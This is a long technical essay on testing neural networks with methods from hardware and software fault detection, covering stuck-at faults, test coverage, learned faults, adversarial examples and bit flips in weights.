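# Testing Neural Networks for Reliability with Methods from Hardware and Software Fault Detection

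## How faults are found in circuits and programs

Fault detection is the branch of engineering that finds defects in circuits and computer programs. Engineers list the possible defects, choose inputs that would expose each one, and compare the outputs with known correct answers. Chip makers test their products this way before selling them, and programmers test code in a similar but looser way. Researchers have applied these methods to neural networks, which are functions learned from data and used to recognise images, transcribe speech and write text. A neural network can go wrong because the chip running it is broken, because the program that trains or runs it contains a mistake, or because the network has learned the wrong thing. The classical methods suit some of these cases better than others because of how they work on ordinary circuits and programs.

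### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A failure is an event in which the system stops delivering correct service to its user. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state, which may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. It is active while it is producing an error and dormant otherwise.

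*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces a short circuit through this chain. To illustrate with a calculator, suppose a short inside the chip leaves the wire for the last binary digit of every sum stuck at 0. The stuck wire is the fault. When the user adds 2 and 2, the last digit should be 0, so the fault stays dormant. When the user adds 2 and 3, the digit should be 1 but the wire carries 0, so the chip holds 4 instead of 5, which is an error. If the display shows 4, the calculator has failed. But if the chip's next step is to halve the sum and round down, the answer is 2 either way, and the error disappears without causing a failure. Many errors disappear like this, so a correct output is weak evidence that a system contains no faults.

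Which cause counts as the fault depends on who is looking for it. A repair shop may stop at the chip, while a semiconductor physicist goes on to the flaw in the material. According to the earlier report, the concept of a fault serves to stop causes from being traced back indefinitely. Avižienis and colleagues define failure as a departure from what the system is meant to do, rather than from its written specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault is in the specification.

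### Stuck-at faults in an AND gate

A chip can have many kinds of physical defects, including missing contacts, impurities and metal that migrates over years of use. Hamdioui notes in *Fault Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from Delft University of Technology, that real defects are too numerous, and often too hard to analyse, to serve as targets for tests. Engineers therefore work from a fault model, a simplified list of faults that represents the defects. The most widely accepted is the stuck-at model, in which a wire is permanently fixed at either 0 or 1, regardless of the value it should carry. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, traces the term to a 1959 paper by R. D. Eldred.

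Take an AND gate with inputs A and B and output Y. Y is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate has three wires, each of which can stick in two ways, so the list has six faults: A stuck at 0, A stuck at 1, B stuck at 0, B stuck at 1, Y stuck at 0 and Y stuck at 1. (In general, as NPTEL's *Introduction to Digital Testing* puts it, a circuit with n wires has 2n such faults, if only one wire is faulty at a time.)

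To detect input A stuck at 1, the tester has to set A to 0, because the stuck wire carries the correct value when A is set to 1. The tester also has to set B to 1, because B = 0 would make the output 0 regardless of A. With A = 0 and B = 1, a working gate outputs 0 and the faulty gate outputs 1. The same reasoning gives the table's entry for each fault and input pattern.

| A | B | Correct Y | Faults that change Y |
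|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Y stuck at 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A stuck at 1, Y stuck at 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | B stuck at 1, Y stuck at 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A stuck at 0, B stuck at 0, Y stuck at 0 |

The patterns 01, 10 and 11 together expose all six faults, so 00 is unnecessary. The other three are all needed because only 01 exposes A stuck at 1, only 10 exposes B stuck at 1, and only 11 exposes the stuck-at-0 faults.

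Fault coverage is the share of the faults in the model that a set of tests detects. All three patterns together detect all six faults, a coverage of 100%. Patterns 01 and 11 alone detect five, a coverage of about 83%, and miss B stuck at 1. The pair 00 and 11 detects only four, about 67%.

Targeting stuck-at faults instead of trying every input may save only one pattern on a small gate, but the saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. Hamdioui points out that an exhaustive test of a ten-input AND gate takes 1,024 patterns. Eleven are enough to detect its 22 stuck-at faults: one with every input at 1, and ten that each set a different input to 0. The Accendo Reliability tutorial uses the example of a circuit with 125 inputs. Such a circuit has about 4 × 10^37 input patterns, and a machine that applied one every nanosecond would need more than 10^21 years to try them all.

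The stuck-at model simplifies real faults, most of all by assuming that a circuit has only one. Malaiya (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Computing*, calculates that without this assumption, k wires that can each be normal, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1 have 3^k − 1 faulty combinations. For a thousand wires that is about 1.3 × 10^477, far too many to list. The assumption does little harm to detection, because tests for all single faults catch almost all multiple ones (Hamdioui's slides give about 99.6%, without a derivation), but Malaiya warns that it works less well for locating faults. Fault coverage also measures only the faults that the model includes. A test set with 100% stuck-at coverage can miss a gate that computes the right value too late, because no wire is stuck, so engineers use separate models and tests for delays.

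### Generating test inputs automatically

Most wires in a chip lie deep inside it, and a tester can set only the input pins and read only the output pins. Automatic test pattern generation software searches for input pin settings that expose a given internal fault. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as detected by an input pattern if at least one output bit of the faulty circuit differs from the corresponding bit of the fault-free circuit.

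The search first activates the fault by sending the wire the opposite of the value it is stuck at. It then has to carry the resulting error to an output pin. At each gate on the way, the other inputs must have values that let the error through, 1 for an AND gate and 0 for an OR gate. The search then works backwards to find input pin settings that produce all these internal values at once. Often two required values conflict, and the search has to undo an earlier choice and try another.

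A worked example from NPTEL uses a circuit with 25 inputs feeding five gates, whose outputs feed one last gate. The suspected fault is that the output of the first gate, an AND gate, is stuck at 1. Setting one of that gate's inputs to 0 activates the fault, and setting the circuit's other 24 inputs to 1 lets the effect reach the circuit's output, which is 0 if the gate works correctly and 1 if its output is stuck. This one pattern, out of about 33 million possible patterns, is enough to detect the fault. It also detects a second possible fault, in which the input set to 0 is itself stuck at 1.

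According to lecture notes by Tahoori, J. P. Roth of IBM published the first complete algorithm for this search in 1966. A complete algorithm finds a test whenever one exists, given enough time. Two later algorithms, PODEM (1981) and FAN, reduced the number of choices to explore, and Li and colleagues report that they still dominate industrial use. The difficulty now lies in the last few faults, which are hard to detect. In one block of NVDLA, an open chip design for running neural networks, 71.8% of all test patterns went to the last 1% of faults. Li and colleagues target such faults by treating each input bit as a probability and adjusting the probabilities step by step towards patterns that detect the fault. On hard-to-detect faults, their method needed 27.3% fewer patterns on average than a leading commercial tool.

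Some faults cannot be detected by any test. Suppose a signal splits into two branches, one branch passes through an inverter, and both meet again at an AND gate. The signal and its opposite are never both 1, so the gate always outputs 0. If its output wire is stuck at 0, the faulty circuit computes the same function as the healthy one, so no input can reveal the fault. Engineers call such a fault redundant. *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting SAT Attack for Logic Locking* (2022) uses a logic solver that can prove that no detecting input exists, whereas a search that gives up leaves open whether the fault is redundant.

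An untestable fault changes no output on its own, but it can still matter when the designers added the redundant wiring on purpose. Isenhart (1968), in *Optimal Test Sets for the Diagnosis of Multiple Output Combinational Nets*, observed that a diagnostic test cannot detect a fault masked by a redundant path, and suggested disabling such paths before testing. Otherwise, a system could lose its redundant paths one by one and pass every test until the last one failed.

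### Testing a program

Chip testing mostly looks for manufacturing defects. Testers presume the design is correct and check whether each chip matches it. Copies of a program are identical, so they all contain the same mistakes, and there is no short list of the mistakes a programmer can make. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly describe hardware testing as usually based on faults and software testing as usually based on criteria, such as "run every line at least once". The exception they name is mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them.

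A program test needs a specification, which states what the program should do, and an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is right. For a chip, the oracle can be a simulation or a reference chip known to be good. For a program, it is generally the specification, sometimes supplemented by a prototype or a second program that another team wrote for the same purpose.

Take a railway whose specification reads: passengers under 12, and passengers aged 65 or over, pay half price; everyone else pays full price. A programmer writes:

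```
def fare(age, price):
    if age < 12 or age > 65:
        price = price / 2
    return price
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. The body of this function has three statements. A test with age 30 and price 10 skips the halving and executes the other two, so coverage is 67%. The function returns 10, as the specification requires. A second test, with age 8 and the same price, executes all three statements, and the function correctly returns 5. Coverage is now 100%, and both tests have passed.

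The function is still wrong. It charges a passenger aged exactly 65 full price instead of half, because the programmer wrote "greater than" where the specification calls for "greater than or equal to". This comparison is the fault, and it stays dormant for most ages. At 65 it makes the condition false, which is the error, and the resulting full fare is the failure. If the price were 0, the error would occur without causing a failure. Stricter criteria do not necessarily reveal the fault. The two existing tests already make the condition both true and false, and a further test at age 70, which makes the second half of the condition true, also passes.

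Statement coverage has other limitations. If the specification also gave free travel to railway staff and the programmer forgot to implement it, the missing code would not lower the coverage score. A careless tester could also call the function, ignore what it returns and still score 100%, because coverage measures only which statements ran. Checking the results requires an oracle. Coverage is useful for finding code that no test has run, but a high score doesn't show that the code is right for inputs nobody tried.

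### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products together with one more constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice replaces negative sums with 0:

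activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2, the sum is 0.2, and so is the result. This result is called the neuron's activation, a term unrelated to the activation of a fault. It becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. The last layer gives the network's output, such as one score for each kind of object that a photograph might show.

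Training sets the network's weights automatically. A program feeds the network many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that distance. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the distance and repeats the process, often millions of times. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs, normally with the weights held fixed. The code that performs inference is ordinary software and the chip that runs it is ordinary hardware, so both can have the kinds of faults already described. But whether the network classifies a photograph as a cat depends mostly on the weights, not on rules written by a programmer.

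### Four conditions of the classical practice

The methods for finding faults in circuits and programs rely on four conditions, none of which holds perfectly even for ordinary machines. Isenhart stated some of them as assumptions in 1968.

1. The possible faults can be listed. Isenhart assumes that the class of failures is "finite and known". The stuck-at model meets this condition by construction, with two faults per wire, and only then does fault coverage have a denominator. Programmers have no such list, which is why they fall back on criteria like statement coverage.

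2. The right output is known. Isenhart defines a test as the application of an input together with a comparison against the known correct output. Without that comparison the patterns for the AND gate would detect nothing. In software the condition is only as strong as the specification, which can itself be incomplete or mistaken.

3. A test gives the same result when repeated. Isenhart assumes faults that do not come and go. Avižienis and colleagues call faults that engineers can trigger at will solid, and the rest elusive. They judge that most of the faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, because the triggering conditions combine internal state and outside requests in ways that rarely recur.

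4. A detected fault has a location where it can be removed. Isenhart's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, with ten possible single stuck-at faults. Three well-chosen tests give each distinguishable fault its own pattern of outputs, which an engineer can look up in a table called a fault dictionary. Three of the ten faults share one pattern, since each forces the carry output to 1, and no test at the pins can separate them. Course notes from the University of New Mexico state the general limit: tests at the pins can locate a fault only to within a group of faults with identical effects. That is often enough, because a technician can replace the whole part. In the fare function the location is a single character, and after correcting it the programmer runs the old tests again to check that the repair has broken nothing else.

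## What counts as a fault in a neural network

A neural network in use can have faults in its hardware, its program or the function it has learned. A physical fault occurs in the chip or memory that stores or computes the network's numbers. A program fault occurs in the code, settings or data handling used to train or serve the network. A learned fault is a defect in the learned function that is present even when the hardware and code work as designed.

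### Fault, error and failure in each kind

Suppose a memory cell holding one bit of a weight is stuck at 1. The stuck cell is a physical fault, and it stays dormant if the correct bit is 1. If the correct bit is 0, the weight is wrong, which is an error, and it changes the activations that depend on it. The network fails if its answer changes. An image classifier reports the class with the highest score, so its scores can change considerably without causing a failure.

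*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) quotes a developer who encountered a common program fault. The program loaded its data with the axes in the wrong order, putting the channels (the red, green and blue values of a colour image, for example) first instead of last, but ran without a warning. The loading code contained the fault, the scrambled array was the error, and any resulting wrong predictions were failures. When this happens during training, the error also affects the weights. The network then still has a learned fault after engineers correct the code, so they have to retrain it.

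*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes learned faults that researchers planted. For one, they collected several hundred photographs of castles and palaces and labelled a building "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, to encourage the network to judge by the sky. The network's reliance on the sky is the fault. It causes no error when a castle is under cloud, but it gives a castle in sunshine a high score for "palace", and the network fails when it gives that answer.

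The error is harder to identify here than in the other two cases. Every wire in a circuit has a correct value, and engineers can check a weight in faulty memory against a good copy. But nobody has specified what value a given neuron should take when the network processes an image of a sunlit castle, so engineers usually have to work backwards from the network's failures to find the error.

The literature does not use the words "error" and "fault" consistently. For example, *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) calls the programmer's mistake an error and its effect on the running program a fault.

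### Faults that developers report

Humbatova and colleagues studied what goes wrong in projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. They took code changes and problem reports from GitHub, where developers share code, and questions with accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. At least two of the researchers examined each of 1,059 items and labelled the cause of the problem. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses networks with many layers.

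The team also interviewed ten researchers and ten practitioners, who gave another 226 reports of faults. These differed from the faults found online. Too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online, while misuse of a framework's functions came up ten times online and never in the interviews. Developers can ask strangers about a line of code more easily than about a poor data set. The final taxonomy sorts 375 reports into 92 types of fault under five main categories.

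| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network's type, structure and layers | Twice as many layers as the task needed |
| Tensors and inputs | The shape, type and format of arrays of numbers | An array with its rows and columns swapped |
| Training | Training data, its preparation, and the settings of the training process | Wrong labels on training examples |
| GPU usage | Code that uses graphics processors | A reference to the wrong device |
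| API | Calls to the framework's functions | A missing call |

Researchers surveyed 21 other developers about 15 groups of faults, and at least half of the developers had encountered each of 13 groups. Problems with training data were the most common. 95% of the developers had encountered them, and most of those said that they took a lot of effort to fix.

The taxonomy covers program faults, including faults in the data. The researchers excluded bugs in the frameworks themselves and ordinary programming mistakes, such as a loop that stops too late. The taxonomy also omits broken hardware, since its GPU category covers code that uses the processor wrongly. None of the 92 types describes weights that change after training, which a memory fault can cause.

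Many of the entries are also called faults only because something else worked better. There is no rule for how many layers a network should have. One interviewee's team started with at least four layers in each half of its network, halved that number, and got better results. Another interviewee found that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of ten or a hundred moved accuracy by as much as 10 to 15%. These comparisons leave open how well a network has to work before it counts as free of faults.

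### Whether a wrong prediction is a fault

Morovati and colleagues write that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate a fault. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the reason that no network can guarantee complete accuracy. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A fault is the cause of a failure, and a failure is a departure from what the system has to do.
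2. Nobody required the network to be right on every input. It only had to reach a certain accuracy, say 85%.
3. The network reached that accuracy.
4. It therefore broke no requirement, and its wrong predictions do not show that it has a fault.

Under these definitions, a system can meet all its requirements and still contain a dormant fault. The argument therefore shows that a network that meets its requirements has not failed, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the network.

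Whether a classifier must answer correctly every time depends on its use. Such a requirement can apply even when no system could always meet it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *MODE* that 100% accuracy is often out of reach, since even people sometimes misrecognise faces. A car maker likewise cannot promise that its cars will recognise every stop sign, but a missed stop sign is still a failure of the car. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is meant to do, and a classifier is meant to label each picture correctly.

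A network can also reach its target accuracy and still have a specific weakness, because the target is an average. Ma and colleagues tested a network that read 88% of handwritten digits correctly but only 74% of the 5s. It would meet a target of 85% while misreading about a quarter of the 5s. Further training on images chosen for this weakness raised its accuracy on 5s to 94% within five minutes, so the misreadings had a cause that engineers could remove and were not simply due to the difficulty of the task.

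*MODE* uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a bug if its accuracy on any one label is lower than it would be if the training data matched the real world perfectly. *MODE* acknowledges that nobody can compute this ideal accuracy, so it counts any improvement as a fix. This definition gives engineers a reason to investigate the 5s, but they can't use it to certify that a network is free of bugs, because a better network might always be possible.

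*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) takes the opposing view that "a misprediction implies the existence of a fault". Engineers treat ordinary programs this way. They would count the fare function's mistake at age 65 as a fault however well the function performed on average. If the requirement is that every output must have a certain property, one output without it is enough to show a fault.

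Several mispredictions can come from the same fault. *DeepGD* (2023) illustrates this with two test sets of equal size. The network mispredicts 70% of the inputs in the first set and 40% in the second, but the second set is more useful because its inputs are more varied and expose more distinct faults. The paper's method groups similar mispredicted inputs and estimates the number of faults from the groups.

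People disagree about whether a single misprediction is a fault mostly because they have different requirements in mind. One wrong output can violate a requirement that applies to every input, but not one about average accuracy. If a project specifies only an accuracy target, engineers can reasonably judge mispredictions by whether they form groups. One misread smudged digit reveals little, but fifty images of sunlit castles all classified as palaces suggest a shared cause, which engineers can sensibly call a learned fault.

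### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Suppose every palace in a correctly labelled data set was photographed under a clear sky and every castle under cloud. One network learns to recognise the buildings, and another learns to recognise the weather. If the test photographs come from the same source, both networks label them all correctly, but in use the second network mislabels every castle photographed on a sunny day.

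D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The training data and the accuracy target do not determine which of many equally accurate functions the network will learn, and the differences between them can matter in use. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same program on the same data can produce different functions.

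Underspecification further weakens the argument from accuracy, because the two networks have the same test score but only one has the fault. Unlike a redundant fault in a circuit, this fault is detectable. A photograph of a sunlit castle would reveal it in the weather network, but the test set contains no such photograph.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In a well-known case, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to notice. Whether such mistakes reveal a fault depends partly on why they happen, and researchers disagree about that.

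Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace them to patterns in the data that really do predict the label. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an adversary has made the worst permitted alteration δ to each input:

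E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

For example, suppose the shape of an animal's ears has an average agreement of 0.9 with its label, and the adversary can lower this agreement by 0.1. The worst case is 0.8, so the feature is robust. A faint texture in the fur has an average agreement of 0.3, but the adversary can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so that the texture indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, since both improve its accuracy.

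Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that real data contain useful but fragile features. They altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked completely mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% when they had picked the new classes at random. It still scored 43.7% when they had always changed each class to the same other class, so that the visible content of the training images was consistently matched with the wrong label. Guessing would score 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify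 ordinary photographs.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that this explanation does not cover every case. Nakkiran altered images so that they fooled one network while ten others still classified them correctly. These alterations fooled newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with them, the new network scored only 2.5% on the ordinary labels.

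He also built a task that, in his view, has no fragile features. The network had to tell almost black images from almost white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands large alterations to the images. A network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after alterations about a hundredth as large. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features explain all adversarial examples, and that removing the bugs would still leave the ones that useful features do explain.

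Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the features predict labels but questions whether they belong to the objects in the pictures. He proposes a third category besides signal and noise, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the sun was, but the camera produced the streak of light, which was not in the scene. A network's processing might likewise produce features that help with prediction without being properties of the objects. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on purpose, since a film director may add lens flares deliberately. Some apparent failures may therefore be artefacts that people need to learn to interpret, and others may come from real properties that people cannot see.

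One of Buckner's suggestions for telling them apart is to look for the same feature with several different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made training images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then trained networks on them by four methods, three of which use no labels. They expressed each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the methods was 0.79 for the robust features and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training. Both kinds of feature came from networks trained with labels, so that alone is unlikely to explain why only the robust ones transferred well. The result supports the view that non-robust features are artefacts,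 but does not settle it.

More recently, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* for a cause inside the network: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features therefore overlap, and an attacker can change one of them a lot by changing many overlapping features slightly. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training against attacks reduced both. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether such training reduced superposition, and they could measure superposition only indirectly. They write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples.

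How to classify an adversarial example depends more on what was required of the network than on this dispute. If the requirement is that alterations too small for people to see must not change the label, every adversarial example is a failure, whatever its cause. The cause still matters for the repair, because stopping training earlier may help a network that has fitted noise but will not stop a network from using a fragile feature that really does predict the label. If the network was only required to be accurate, then on Ilyas and colleagues' account it did what it was trained to do, and the fault is in the specification.

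### A fault that comes in degrees

Even when the requirement is exact, a network's faults can differ in size from those of a circuit. For example, suppose a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, should fire (give an output above 0) when their sum exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 achieve this. Each input lies between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely.

Suppose the first weight is 1 + d instead of 1, where d is a small positive number. The neuron then fires when (1 + d)x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. With d = 0.1 and inputs 0.6 and 0.38, the correct sum is 0.98, so the neuron should not fire, but the faulty sum is 1.04, so it does.

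The wrong answers fill a thin triangle between the correct boundary and the faulty one. Both boundaries start at the corner where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. On the bottom edge of the square, where x₂ = 0, the correct boundary ends at x₁ = 1 and the faulty one at x₁ = 1/(1 + d). The triangle has a height of 1 and a base of 1 − 1/(1 + d), which equals d/(1 + d), so its area is

share of inputs with a wrong answer = d / (2(1 + d))

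For d = 0.1 this is 4.5% of inputs, and for d = 0.001 it is 0.05%. A tester who picks inputs at random needs about 65 for a 95% chance of detecting the larger fault and about 6,000 for the smaller one.

An AND gate with input A stuck at 1 gives a wrong answer for exactly one of its four input patterns, and the tester knows which. A neuron's weight, unlike a stuck wire, can be wrong by any amount d, so the stuck-at approach has no finite list of faults from which to calculate coverage unless engineers choose a few values of d to represent the rest. They also have to decide how large d must be to count as a fault, since even storing the weight with fewer digits changes it slightly.

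One also cannot tell from the weight alone that it is wrong. If the second weight were also 1.1 and the bias −1.1, the neuron would fire for the same inputs as the correct one. In a full network, many more weights and biases can compensate for one another in this way. Ma and colleagues observe that misbehaviour usually involves a large set of neurons, and that engineers cannot correct individual weights the way they correct lines of code. Tools that locate faults in networks therefore tend to rank the suspected parts.

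### Hard cases

Suppose a bit flip (a stored bit changing from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0) alters a weight and makes the network more accurate. The hardware still has a physical fault, and the altered weight is still an error because it differs from the trained value. Whether there is a failure depends on the requirement. If the hardware has to reproduce the trained network's outputs, every changed output is a failure, even if it is now correct. If the requirement concerns only correct labels, the user has lost nothing so far. But engineers have not tested the altered network, and the next flip may do harm.

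A network can also make errors because it correctly learned bad data, for example by classifying vans as buses after training on vans labelled as buses. Humbatova and colleagues count wrong labels as a fault in the training data, so the mislabelling is a program fault, and it has produced a learned fault relative to the real task. A test set with the same mislabelling would hide both faults, because the network's outputs would match the wrong labels. Correcting the labels repairs the data, but the learned fault remains until someone retrains the network. Wrong labels can also affect the network beyond the mislabelled examples, as in Nakkiran's task, where fitting them made the network fragile on almost every image.

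Finally, people may disagree about what an image shows. If half of them see a wolf and half a husky, and there is no record of which animal it was, neither answer is a failure. Buckner extends this point to adversarial images, arguing that because most are artificial, there is no fact about what they depict. His claim is stronger for patterns generated from nothing than for the altered panda, which began as a photograph of an actual animal. Engineers can still write a requirement for disputed images, for example that a network must accept either label or report low confidence. A network that answers "wolf" with 99% confidence would then fail, even if the animal was a wolf.

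## How hardware faults change what a network computes

Physical faults differ in how long they last. A transient fault happens once and leaves the chip undamaged, as when a neutron from cosmic radiation flips a stored bit. A permanent fault stays in the chip. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some permanent defects, which engineers call intermittent faults, cause errors only some of the time. For example, a worn connection may pass signals too late when the chip is hot but on time when it is cool. Such faults violate the classical condition that a test gives the same result when repeated.

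Many memories have some protection, such as an error-correcting code, which stores a few extra bits with each piece of data. The common version corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that these codes do not cover mistakes made during a calculation and can miss three or more flips in memory. Engineers call a fault masked if it has no effect on the output. If a fault is not masked, the hardware may correct its effect, or detect it and stop the program. Otherwise the fault causes silent data corruption, which is a wrong result that raises no alarm.

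Silent data corruption is rare on a single chip but occurs regularly in the clusters that train large language models. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it, and Google estimated one event every week or two for Gemini, according to Tyagi and colleagues. Meta used up to 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), so its figure equals about one event per 400 years of running a single GPU. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, attribute 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected GPU interruptions to silent data corruption. Both companies could count only the corruption they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

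### One flipped bit in a weight

How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its position in the number. Many networks train in bfloat16, a format with 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. Apart from a few special codes, the stored value is

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0, so its bits are 0 01111110 0000000. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the fraction to 1 and the weight to 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or about 0.5039. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

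The neuron from the introduction to neural networks has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2, so its activation, a, is 0.2. If the next layer computes a score of 1 + a for "cat" and 3 − a for "dog", the scores are 1.2 and 2.8, and the network outputs "dog". It will switch to "cat" only if a rises above 1.

| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New weight | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
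| None | 0.5 | 0.2 | Dog |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 | 0.2078 | Dog |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.7 | Dog |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 1.2 | Cat |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 | 0 | Dog |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | Infinite | Cat |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0 | Dog |

The activation in the sixth row is infinite because twice 1.7 × 10^38 is larger than the format can represent. Of the 16 possible bit flips, 14 do not change the network's answer. Flipping one of the seven fraction bits raises the weight to 0.75 at most. Six of the eight exponent bits are 1, so flipping any one of them shrinks the weight. Flipping the sign bit makes the neuron's output 0.

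The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes most trained weights. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128 if the weight's absolute value is below 1, and otherwise turns the weight into infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. An infinite value can also produce NaN in a later layer, if that layer subtracts infinity from infinity or multiplies infinity by 0. The error can then spread, because any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

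### Why most flips are masked

Even the worst flip in the table does no harm on some inputs. If the neuron's first input is 0, its product with the corrupted weight is also 0. If that input is −2, the sum falls to minus infinity and the neuron outputs 0, as it would with the correct weight. Smaller errors often have no effect on the result either, because a neuron in a real layer may add up thousands of products. A slight error in one barely changes the total and is unlikely to change which score is highest.

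Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, calculated how small errors travel between layers. They treat the activations x, the weights w and the errors Δ as independent random numbers centred on zero. If each neuron adds up m products, the variances (the average squared sizes) in the next layer are

var(x_next) ≈ m · var(w) · var(x)

var(Δ_next) ≈ m · var(w) · var(Δ)

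In this derivation, the error and the activations grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same from layer to layer. An error of about 1% of a typical activation in an early layer is still about 1% at the output, where it can change the prediction only if the two highest scores are almost equal. The derivation ignores the activation function and assumes many small random errors, so it does not apply when a fault changes a single weight to 10^38.

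The number format also limits the damage. Engineers often convert a trained network to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation, and choose the range, from −B to B, that the integers will cover. Flipping the top bit then changes a value by B and flipping the next changes it by B/2, so no flip can produce a value near 10^38. Huang and colleagues use quantisation to explain a disagreement between two earlier experiments. In one, accuracy fell sharply when one bit in ten million was wrong, while in the other it began to fall only above one bit in 100,000. They conclude that both results were correct and differed because the experiments had quantised their networks differently.

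### The belief that networks tolerate faults by nature

Neural networks were inspired by the brain, which loses cells without obvious loss of function, and many researchers long expected networks to share this tolerance. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) reviews the early evidence. One study removed neurons from a network without damaging its performance. Another found that a Hopfield network, an early design that stores patterns, could tolerate losses of up to 40%. Some researchers concluded that many components of a neural computer did not need to be particularly reliable. Others objected that tolerance depended on the training method and even on the network's starting weights.

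The usual experiment set weights to zero to imitate broken connections. Researchers called this fault "stuck at 0", although the stuck-at model for circuits fixes the value of a single wire, not a whole weight. Kulakov and colleagues instead disabled random neurons in a simulated network of 2,000 neurons that had learned 20 pairs of patterns, and repeated each test 1,000 times. The network gave the correct result 90% of the time with 2% of its neurons disabled, 60% with 5% disabled, and 50% with 10% disabled. They call fault tolerance intrinsic to neural networks in their abstract, but conclude in their results section that designers have to build it in. The results fit the second view better, since the network failed 40% of the time with only 5% of its neurons disabled.

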